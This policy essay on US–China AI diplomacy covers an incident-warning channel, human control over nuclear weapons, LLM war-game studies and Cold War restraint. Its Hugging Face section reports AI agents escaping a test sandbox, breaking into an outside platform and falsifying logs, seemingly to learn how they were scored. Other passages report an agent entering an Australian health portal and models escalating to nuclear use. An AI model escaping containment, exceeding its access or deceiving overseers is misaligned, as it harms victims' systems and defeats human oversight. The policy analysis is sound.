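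Liu argues that AI is changing too fast for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. He proposes that the two countries adjust their response as the risk changes, using terms that officials, companies and researchers all understand. The countries would need to agree on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which model behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. They would not have to share core technology or model parameters, or adopt the same industrial policy. Liu wants this minimal cooperation to continue even if the technological rivalry gets worse.

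The summary doesn't include a set of levels, but a simple version for agents that exceed their instructions might look like this.

| What the agent has done | Who has to know |
|---|---|
| Exceeded its permissions inside its developer's own systems | The developer |
| Broken into an outside system in its own country | The developer's government |
| Broken into a system in the other country | The other government, within a day |
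| Disrupted a hospital, power grid or military system in the other country | Both leaders, at once |

A scale like this lets officials respond to a small incident without treating it as a crisis, and they can revise one row without renegotiating the rest. But it still needs fixed boundaries between rows, because someone has to decide whether an agent that copied a few files from a hospital has "disrupted" the hospital, and a government that wants to avoid embarrassment will choose the milder row.

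Liu's colleague Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, is more favourable to red lines. After the summit, Li proposed a system for early warning and incident notices, and clear red lines for high-risk behaviour. The two proposals can be combined by using levels, which suit the gradual growth of AI capabilities, and adding a few fixed triggers so that officials can decide quickly whether to call.

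Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks because many of their most advanced models are closed to outsiders. The concern is reasonable, but a duty that fell mainly on American companies would give Beijing far more information than Washington would get. An incident channel needs the same disclosure rule for both countries, and the rule should cover Chinese developers whose models anyone can download.

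### What the channel still needs

The two governments have agreed to set up the channel but have settled little else about it. Bessent has said it should let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He has also said the talks could cover protocols for uncontrollable agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports.

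It isn't clear that the channel is working yet. On 5 October, CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) reported that Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said he understood it was already running. Five weeks later Bessent still said the two countries were establishing it, and on 12 November EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as under development. These accounts may be compatible, since Bessent and He Lifeng can already contact each other, but a permanent line with trained staff and agreed rules takes longer. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told CCTV News that time was very short in September, so the two sides mostly stated their positions and left specific problems for November.

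Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents at home. The United States has the bigger gap. A 2025 California law gave developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The reports go to the state government, and the definition focuses mainly on death and injury, so it could miss a break-in that hurts nobody. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. Beijing might therefore learn of an American accident on a Chinese network long before Washington did.

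The governments then need to decide how serious an incident must be before one calls the other. Triolo expects one likely trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These two thresholds are far apart, and most incidents seen so far fall between them. Sun Bingyan, of China's University of International Relations, says in iFeng's *围绕AI议题，中美后续沟通重点是什么？* (2026) that the two countries still have to work out which events they must discuss promptly to avoid misjudgments.

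The two governments could most easily find out how much they disagree by reviewing past cases. Each could go through the same ten known incidents and mark the ones it would have expected a call about. The differences would show which words need defining, and neither government would have to reveal anything new.

Each country also needs people to answer the other's warnings. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, who could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. The US Commerce Department has a centre that tests AI models, and China has a network of AI safety institutes, but neither controls its country's response to an attack. Technical staff would need to be able to quickly reach the people who do. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders.

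Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A warning can reveal how a model works, how well its developer monitors it, or which flaw the model used to break in. The flaw is particularly awkward to share because the victim needs to know it to repair it. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required technology suppliers to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, so an American company could reasonably fear that Chinese intelligence would use an unrepaired flaw against others. A first message could omit the flaw and give only the times, the servers involved, whether the agent was still running and whom to contact. The company would still have to disclose the flaw soon afterwards, preferably when it released a repair to everyone.

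### The Hugging Face attack with a Chinese victim

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. An independent investigation by METR, published in August, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them.

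According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

Suppose the agents had broken into a similar platform in China. Its engineers would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders forging records to cover their tracks, and would probably have traced some of them to servers in the United States. It would have looked very much like an intelligence operation. If the engineers had noticed on the first day, Chinese officials could have known within hours, while the US government would have been unaware of the intrusion because OpenAI was unaware of it too.

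A channel only for admitting one's own accidents would have been useless until 20 July. The 1971 agreement let either side ask about an unexplained incident, and the AI channel needs the same provision. On 11 or 12 July, Beijing could have sent the servers' addresses and asked whether anyone in America recognised them. American officials could then have traced the customer through the cloud companies that ran the servers. If everyone had cooperated, OpenAI might have stopped its agents within a day or two.

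Beijing might not have asked, because asking would have revealed how much its engineers could see and, if the attack was deliberate, given the attackers time to erase the evidence. American officials might have suspected that China was trying to learn about American cyber operations. They would also have needed either the companies' goodwill or the legal power to make them answer quickly.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, Washington would have had the embarrassing task of telling Beijing that an American company's AI agents had broken into a Chinese computer by mistake during a test of their hacking skills. This would have been true, but Beijing might have doubted it, as it doubted Washington's explanation in 1999 that outdated maps had led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and quoted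 by The Straits Times, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

### Telling an accident from an attack

An example shows how much a notice could help. Suppose Beijing believes that of every 100 such break-ins, 80 are accidents and 20 are deliberate. Suppose also that Washington promptly reports 90% of the accidents but passes off half of the deliberate attacks as accidents. Beijing would then receive 72 honest notices and 10 dishonest ones, so a notice would lower its estimate of the chance that a break-in was deliberate from 20% to about 12%.

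Silence has a larger effect. Of the 18 break-ins without a notice, 10 would be attacks, so the chance that such a break-in was an attack would rise to 56%. If Beijing expects a prompt warning and the company has not yet noticed its own accident, the accident looks worse than it would without the channel. This is the best argument for setting up domestic reporting before the channel opens, or at least for telling the other side how slow the reporting is.

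Evidence that is hard to fake would help far more than a bare statement. If Washington could attach such evidence to all 72 honest notices and forge it for only two of the attacks, the chance that a break-in backed by this evidence was deliberate would fall below 3%. The numbers are invented, but good evidence would have this effect with any plausible numbers.

Convincing evidence may be difficult to produce. OpenAI could show Beijing its plans for the test and the agents' messages to one another, but every log is less convincing when agents falsify logs. Stopping the attack on request proves only that someone in America could stop it, which would also be true if an intelligence agency were behind it. METR's independent account was more persuasive, but it appeared about six weeks after the attack, and METR is an American organisation. Chinese officials would probably want their own experts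 to see the records, and OpenAI would not readily agree.

Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government won't report an attack that it ordered, but it might well report one by criminals or terrorists on its territory, particularly if it feared being blamed. A government could also use the channel to pass off its own attack as an accident. If the other side discovered even one such lie, it would put very little trust in later warnings, so a government that values the channel has some reason to use it honestly.

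### False alarms and late warnings

AI can also produce false warnings. According to CCTV News, CNN reported in September 2026 that the US military had prepared to board a merchant ship on the high seas because an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying nuclear material. At the last moment, an officer rechecked the report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran and shadowed it for weeks. Inspectors found none on board.

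The same thing could happen on the incident channel if companies rely on AI to detect incidents. Suppose American developers record 1,000 suspicious actions by their agents in a year, and five of them involve real break-ins in China. A screening program that catches all five and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce about 55 warnings, 50 of them false. Chinese officials would soon stop taking the warnings seriously. If human reviewers removed nine in ten of the false ones, about half of the remaining warnings would be real. The review takes time, so the sender should state in the first message how certain it is and whether a person has checked the evidence.

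Companies and governments are more likely to warn too late than too often. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting medical data got into a portal run by Australia's health and welfare institute. OpenAI discovered this in August but did not tell the Australians until 10 September, when it emailed them nearly three months after the break-in, according to CCTV News. Australia is a close American ally, and an American company would have had even less reason to hurry if the victim had been Chinese.

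After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires its members to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them. Other countries can usually detect the radiation from a large accident, but an AI agent that breaks into a network, copies some files and deletes the records may leave nothing to detect.

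CCTV News argues that the notification rules should cover which events to report, how quickly, what to share and the consequences of not complying. Consequences will be the hardest part between two governments that recognise no higher authority. Each government can punish its own companies for staying silent, but companies will be slow to report an incident if they expect new restrictions or a public scandal to follow. Governments could promise lighter treatment to developers that report early.

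### Rules for agents at large

The Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the need for crisis calls by making captains more careful, and some of its rules could plausibly be adapted to AI. The two countries could agree that developers will not test agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks on any system with a route to the open internet. Agents could carry an identifying mark, as ships fly flags, so that a victim would know whom to contact. American and Chinese engineers could meet once a year, as the naval officers did, to review incidents away from the politics of a summit.

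The comparison is limited because a captain takes orders from his navy and the other side can see his ship. OpenAI's agents had already broken the rules of their own test, so they might have removed an identifying mark too. The duties would therefore have to fall on the developer, and neither government could see whether the other's developers were complying until something escaped. A rule about isolating dangerous tests is still worth having, because every competent developer should want to isolate them anyway.

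The two governments will also need to practice using the channel. Operators in Washington and Moscow tested the hotline every hour by sending each other passages of text. Before the September summit, Li proposed in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that the two countries rehearse extreme AI scenarios together. They could start with the Hugging Face attack. Chinese officials would receive falsified logs and some American server addresses, while American officials would be dealing with a company that had noticed nothing. Both governments could then time how long it took to connect the evidence to the company.

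## Human control over nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the only specific rule on military AI that both governments have put in writing. Few people would disagree with it, but AI may already have shaped most of what a leader knows by the time they decide whether to fire.

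### The steps before a launch

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia or China and the United States. Satellites detect the heat of its engines soon after launch, radars pick up the warheads later, and officers in a warning centre judge whether the signals show a real attack. If they think so, they connect the president with his military commanders, who describe his options. He chooses one and confirms his identity with a code. The armed forces send the order to the missile crews, who check that it is genuine before they fire. These steps may leave the president less than ten minutes to decide.

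AI could enter at each step of this chain, which officials call nuclear command and control.

| Step | What AI might do | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Early warning** | Pick out missile launches in satellite and radar data | Report an attack that isn't happening |
| **Analysis** | Combine sensor data with intelligence on the enemy's plans | Build a convincing story around one bad signal |
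| **Options** | Draft strike plans and predict the enemy's response | Leave out the option of waiting |
| **Transmission** | Route orders around damaged communication links | Delay an order or pass on a forged one |
| **Launch** | Fire when certain conditions are met | Start a war that nobody ordered |

Most public fear concerns the last row of the table, but armed forces have much better reasons to want AI for the tasks in the rows above it. A commander with only ten minutes would want to spend less of that time sorting data. General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded US nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI could help commanders absorb information faster but must never make decisions for them.

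Those earlier uses have their own dangers. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that developers have very little data for training or testing an AI system for this work. Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so a system can do well in simulations and still fail in a real crisis. An enemy might also corrupt the training data so that the system ignores certain threats, and this might go unnoticed until a crisis. Officers under pressure may trust a machine's recommendation too much because it seems more objective than a colleague's.

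### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. US–Soviet relations were very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov reported a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

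Petrov later gave several reasons. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense to him. The satellite system was new and he didn't trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although it was too early for it to have detected incoming warheads. He also admitted he had been far from certain. He had no power to launch anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar to confirm the attack whatever he told them.

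Petrov doubted the alarm because he had some idea of how a war would start, which he could not have learned from the satellite data. He did not know that night that sunlight reflected off clouds had caused the alarm. A modern AI system might have rejected it too, if its developers had trained it to recognize such reflections.

Rough numbers show how much this kind of knowledge matters. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, and a warning system never misses a real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over 100,000 days it would produce about ten false alarms and one real one, so each alarm would have only a 9% chance of being real. If AI cut false alarms by 90%, that chance would rise to about 50%, a big improvement but still far too low to justify firing back.

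If a crisis raised the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000, an alarm from the original system would have a 91% chance of being real. The satellites would be no more reliable than before, so nearly all of the difference would come from the estimate of how likely the enemy was to attack. An AI system that made this estimate from alarming news and intelligence reports could make a false alarm look almost certainly real. People can make the same mistake, but they can also call the other side to check.

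Separate sources of evidence are the other protection. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. They could not have done this if a single AI model had combined all the sensor data and given them only its conclusion. An AI system is therefore much safer if it lets officers see the original data.

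### Why the Soviet Union automated retaliation

Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. They were particularly worried about new American missiles in West Germany, which they believed could reach Moscow within minutes. In response, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. It entered service in 1985.

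According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch on the Perimeter system in a crisis. It would then watch for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether it could still reach the military's high command. If it detected explosions and the high command had gone silent, a few officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast the order to fire to the surviving nuclear forces. The designers had also considered a version with no officers, but the Soviet leadership did not adopt it.

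The Soviet Perimeter system was partly meant to make leaders more patient. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, because retaliation would follow even if he died. Without it, he had to choose between firing at once and perhaps losing the chance to fire at all. Perimeter therefore helped crisis stability, but because Moscow kept it secret, it could not discourage Americans from trying to kill the Soviet leadership.

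The Soviet Perimeter system is a reason to be cautious about a simple rule against automation. A government may automate part of its retaliation out of fear rather than aggression, and the automation may reduce the pressure to fire early. But the officers in the bunker were still essential, because without them the system might have treated an earthquake and a failed cable as the destruction of the Soviet government.

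### Language models in a simulated crisis

Nobody can test AI advice in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In each game, two players controlled fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two models and one against a copy of itself.

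On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one. Both players moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear actions carried a 5–15% chance of an accident, which made the action up to three steps more severe than the player had chosen. Only that player knew it was an accident.

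At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a player threatened a strategic nuclear attack, one aimed at the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, according to the main text, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out war, although some of the footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices.

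Over more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time.

The game's rules explain a good deal of these alarming results. The player who took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead won the game. The score did not count the millions of deaths that a real president would have to consider before using nuclear weapons to win a border dispute. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them dramatic and tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios the aggressor was told that its opportunity might not come again. No humans played under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show that the models were more warlike than people would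 have been.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding firmly and that newer models may behave differently. He also summarises two 2024 studies with similar findings. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The second study is especially useful because the biggest gap in Payne's design is the lack of a comparison with human experts.

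Payne's most important finding for nuclear command is probably the effect of deadlines. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because no scenario was run both with and without one. Still, an armed force that tested an AI adviser without deadlines could easily conclude that it was safe, and then consult it when a president had ten minutes to decide.

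No government is known to be planning to let a language model decide on nuclear war, and Payne says no one proposes it. The experiment is more relevant to the analysis and options steps, where a paragraph in a leader's briefing could present a model's view of the enemy without any sign that a machine wrote it.

### How the Lima agreement came about

The United States, Britain and France made a broader promise two years before Lima. In a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they said they would keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain had made a similar promise that June in its policy on military AI, and the United States repeated the joint promise in its Nuclear Posture Review in October. American officials then pressed China and Russia to make the same promise.

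Many people expected China to agree to human control over nuclear weapons in November 2023. Days before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, the South China Morning Post reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. The two leaders announced talks on AI instead. In September 2024, China declined to endorse the document from a conference on military AI in Seoul.

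A reporter in Lima asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether Beijing had changed its position since then. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he replied, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). "We had this agreement today." He left the reporter to infer the rest.

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English wording is identical in the main Chinese readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints beside the American one, except that the presidents stressed this need rather than affirmed it.

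The surrounding text differed more. The White House added that both leaders wanted to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The main Chinese readout left out both points and mentioned only cooperation and the benefits of AI. A spokesperson's longer account, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), included both, so Beijing was not rejecting them. But Beijing gave the nuclear rule more prominence than any other statement about the dangers of military AI.

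### What the agreement covers

The agreement was new mainly for China, since it was a shorter version of existing US policy. Beijing had never made this statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and the two countries had never made it together. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considered it the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

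The US–China wording on human control is not very precise. Neither government has explained what "human control" requires, and the sentence itself does not mention AI. A leader who studies the evidence and rejects the machine's advice has control, but arguably so does one who has 90 seconds and approves whatever appears on the screen. The wording doesn't clearly rule out the fully automatic system that the Soviet Union rejected, because a leader who switched on such a system could say that he had decided in advance to use nuclear weapons and that the machine was only carrying out his decision.

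The agreement is also narrow. Of the five steps, it clearly covers the leader's choice and a launch that no person has ordered. It does not cover early warning, analysis or the preparation of options. The 2022 promise went further by including the actions that inform a decision. If an AI system had told Petrov's superiors that the five missiles were real, and they had then chosen to retaliate, people would have controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons but still started a war because of a false alarm caused by sunlight. The agreement also does not cover other weapons, such as underwater drones that could threaten the other side's nuclear submarines.

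The agreement has no legal force. The presidents signed nothing, and it exists only as a sentence in each government's account of their meeting. Biden had two months left in office, and Sullivan said he had received no assurance that Donald Trump would carry it out.

Finally, neither side can check whether the other is complying. A satellite can count missile silos, but it can't show whether a person or a program gives the launch order. Neither government would let the other examine its command system, because anyone who understood the system would know how to disable it. Even an honest demonstration would only show how the system worked that day.

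### What a cheap promise is worth

Some of these weaknesses would matter less if either country had given something up. Sullivan said he did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. Leaders have strong reasons to keep that control, especially in China, where the Communist Party has always insisted on commanding the armed forces. Agreeing not to do something that neither side wants to do requires no concession. In *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) reported that it was unclear whether anything more would follow.

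Sullivan defended the Lima agreement by saying that "you need to start somewhere". He saw a long-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI agreeing on almost nothing about either technology. He described the agreement as nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which he said concerned the number of weapons and where countries deploy them.

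This defence has merit because the promise could become harder to keep. The Soviet Union built Perimeter when it feared losing its leaders in a first strike. China has far fewer warheads than the United States and could develop the same fear if AI made its missiles easier to find. The Pentagon already believes that China is moving toward firing on warning, before enemy warheads land, which would leave its leaders very little time to decide. They could then begin to find automation attractive.

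An automated system could also look attractive as a way to strengthen threats. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it, because no leader can lose his nerve at the last moment. To gain this advantage, a government would have to announce the automation, openly breaking the promise made in Lima. That would do diplomatic damage even without a treaty. Keeping the system secret would avoid this damage, but it would not make the government's threats more credible.

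The promise may also help Chinese and American officials who oppose automating part of the launch process, because they can now point out that their own president has ruled it out. Outsiders cannot measure this effect, and it depends on the president still caring about the promise.

The agreement was worth making, but it protects against the less likely danger. To guard against false warnings, each government could also promise that a person will check the original data from at least two kinds of sensor before anyone tells its leader that an attack is under way. This is roughly what the American officers did in 1979. Neither government would have to reveal how its sensors work, and each would benefit from the other's caution even if it could not confirm that the other was keeping the promise.

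### American law and the votes at the UN

The United States took the first step after Lima in December 2024, when Biden signed the annual defence act. The act made it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. It also mentions validating communications from commanders, one of the technical steps that the Lima sentence leaves out. But the provision only states policy and sets no penalty for ignoring it. An earlier bill would have barred federal money for any AI system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

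Internationally, the record of both countries got worse.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Call to action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023** | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| **Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, September 2024** | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| **UN committee vote on military AI, November 2024** | In favour | Not opposed |
| **UN committee vote on military AI, November 2025** | Against | Not opposed |
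| **UN vote on AI in nuclear command, December 2025** | Against | Abstained |
| **Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026** | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The conferences in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña belong to one series on the responsible military use of AI. About a third of the countries at the A Coruña conference signed its declaration.

The two UN resolutions on military AI in general were very similar. In 2024 only North Korea and Russia voted against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States joined them, along with Israel and Burundi. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States said the resolution could lead to a global regime with central control over a critical technology. The resolution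 itself encouraged governments to address the opportunities and problems of military AI and set up a three-day meeting to discuss them. The US position changed with the new administration, which was sceptical of international rules on AI.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution on nuclear command introduced by Mexico, by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. It demanded that countries keep "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming this. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS.

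Strangely, the United States, Britain and France voted against a principle very close to their own 2022 promise. According to RSIS, they said the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason for abstaining. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. These explanations are consistent with the Lima agreement, which leaves governments free to use AI in everything that happens before the decision. They also suggest that the Lima wording was deliberately narrow, since both Washington and Beijing want to keep that freedom.

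The resolution is not binding, and a vote against it does not mean a country plans to give up human control over nuclear weapons. But the two governments passed up an easy chance to repeat what their presidents had said a year earlier.

### The understanding on "major military actions"

Trump and Xi discussed military AI at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They may have gone much further than the Lima agreement, or hardly any further. The evidence for their understanding is what Bessent told CNBC the next day, and VOA reports that no written statement includes it.

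According to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, Bessent said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI, and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

A rule could require human involvement in every military decision, in major actions, or only in launching an operation. Many warships have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because no sailor could react in time. A rule covering every decision would seem to forbid this, while a rule covering major actions probably would not. If a general ordered a thousand drones to attack and they spent the next six hours choosing their own targets, a rule covering only the launch would permit it, because a person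 was involved in that step. The rule covering major actions might not, depending on whether the whole attack counts as one action or each strike counts separately.

"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since a person who forwards a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision. The Shenzhen understanding is vaguer than the Lima agreement but covers far more than the single decision addressed there. It should include any use of nuclear weapons, which could hardly be a minor action, but in his reported remarks Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons or say whether Trump stood by Biden's agreement.

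In his published remarks from the meeting, Xi made a general call to keep AI under human control, which is consistent with all three versions and so does not confirm any one of them. Chinese and American officers today would probably give different accounts of what their presidents agreed.

Bessent's statement that competition over AI would not affect the understanding seems too optimistic. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. A side that waits for a person to approve each step may lose to one that doesn't. Liao fears that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, wartime commanders will come to rely on AI recommendations. He also thinks researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war, and wants them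 to develop these before a disaster makes the work urgent.

His suggestion would be a good way to turn the understanding into a rule. Officers from both countries could go through cases such as a defensive gun, a drone swarm, a cyberattack on a warning radar and a missile strike on an airfield, and mark where in each a person has to approve. Even a short agreed list would give commanders clearer guidance than the word "major" does.

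### The declaration with Russia

The declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Vladimir Putin that day does not mention AI. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. In one, the leaders repeat the Reagan–Gorbachev sentence on nuclear war and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks. The others concern United Nations reform, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

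Reactions to the declaration were mostly cool. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, wrote that the text fitted on an index card and probably belonged in the trash. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the nuclear sentence but wanted action to follow it. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

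Leaving AI out of the declaration was a missed opportunity. Russia had argued at the UN that the nuclear powers should discuss AI in nuclear command among themselves before the General Assembly did, and the leaders of the three largest were now meeting. The US and China had already endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the US under an earlier president. Adding the Lima wording would have taken one line and extended that commitment to Russia, which had built Perimeter.

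The promised dialogue could still address this, since a false warning from an AI system is a nuclear risk. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials from the three countries would keep coordinating after the summit. They could begin by asking Russia whether Perimeter is in service and whether it still needs officers in the bunker to give the launch order.

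## Restraint without a treaty

Once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, Kissinger and Allison write, each "learned to limit itself" and looked for ways to persuade the other to do the same. Some of this restraint was not negotiated. A government stopped doing something, announced it and waited to see how its rival would respond. That can take days, whereas the SALT agreements took years, so it ought to suit a technology that changes as fast as AI. The danger for the government that acts first is that its rival may not reciprocate.

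### Osgood's scheme

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, set out rules for this kind of restraint in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called the method "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT.

A government begins with a step small enough to leave it safe even if its rival takes advantage. It chooses a step the rival can check, announces it beforehand and carries it out on schedule. It invites a response but does not wait for a promise. If the rival reciprocates, the government takes a bigger step next. If the rival exploits the step, the government pushes back just enough to restore its position and then tries again. Throughout, it keeps the forces it needs for retaliation.

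Osgood wanted a series of steps because a suspicious rival can dismiss any single one as a trick. Suppose Moscow thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington is sincere, and expects a sincere government to carry out 90% of the steps it announces and an insincere one to carry out half. Moscow's estimate would rise to 31% after one completed step, 59% after three and 83% after five. But Moscow learns nothing if it cannot see whether Washington did what it announced.

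### Four Cold War attempts

The Soviet Union announced a halt to nuclear testing on 31 March 1958. It had just finished a large series of tests and knew that the United States was about to begin one, so the United States went ahead. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when test-ban talks would open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union stopped too. After a last burst of tests, both had stopped by early November. Eisenhower let his formal commitment lapse at the end of 1959, but neither country tested again until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series of dozens of explosions, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. Such a series takes months to prepare. The United States had let its own preparations run down, and although it resumed underground testing within two weeks, it did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

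On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He gave up little by this, because both sides had finished their latest atmospheric series months earlier. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming the Voice of America. The test ban treaty was ready for signature within eight weeks. In April 1964 the two governments announced parallel cuts in their production of material for bombs. Kennedy's halt fits Osgood's scheme better than any other case, but it came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, which had given both leaders a strong reason to want some form of mutual restraint.

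Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, without asking Moscow for anything in return. A 1972 convention banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans were still making the weapons in secret.

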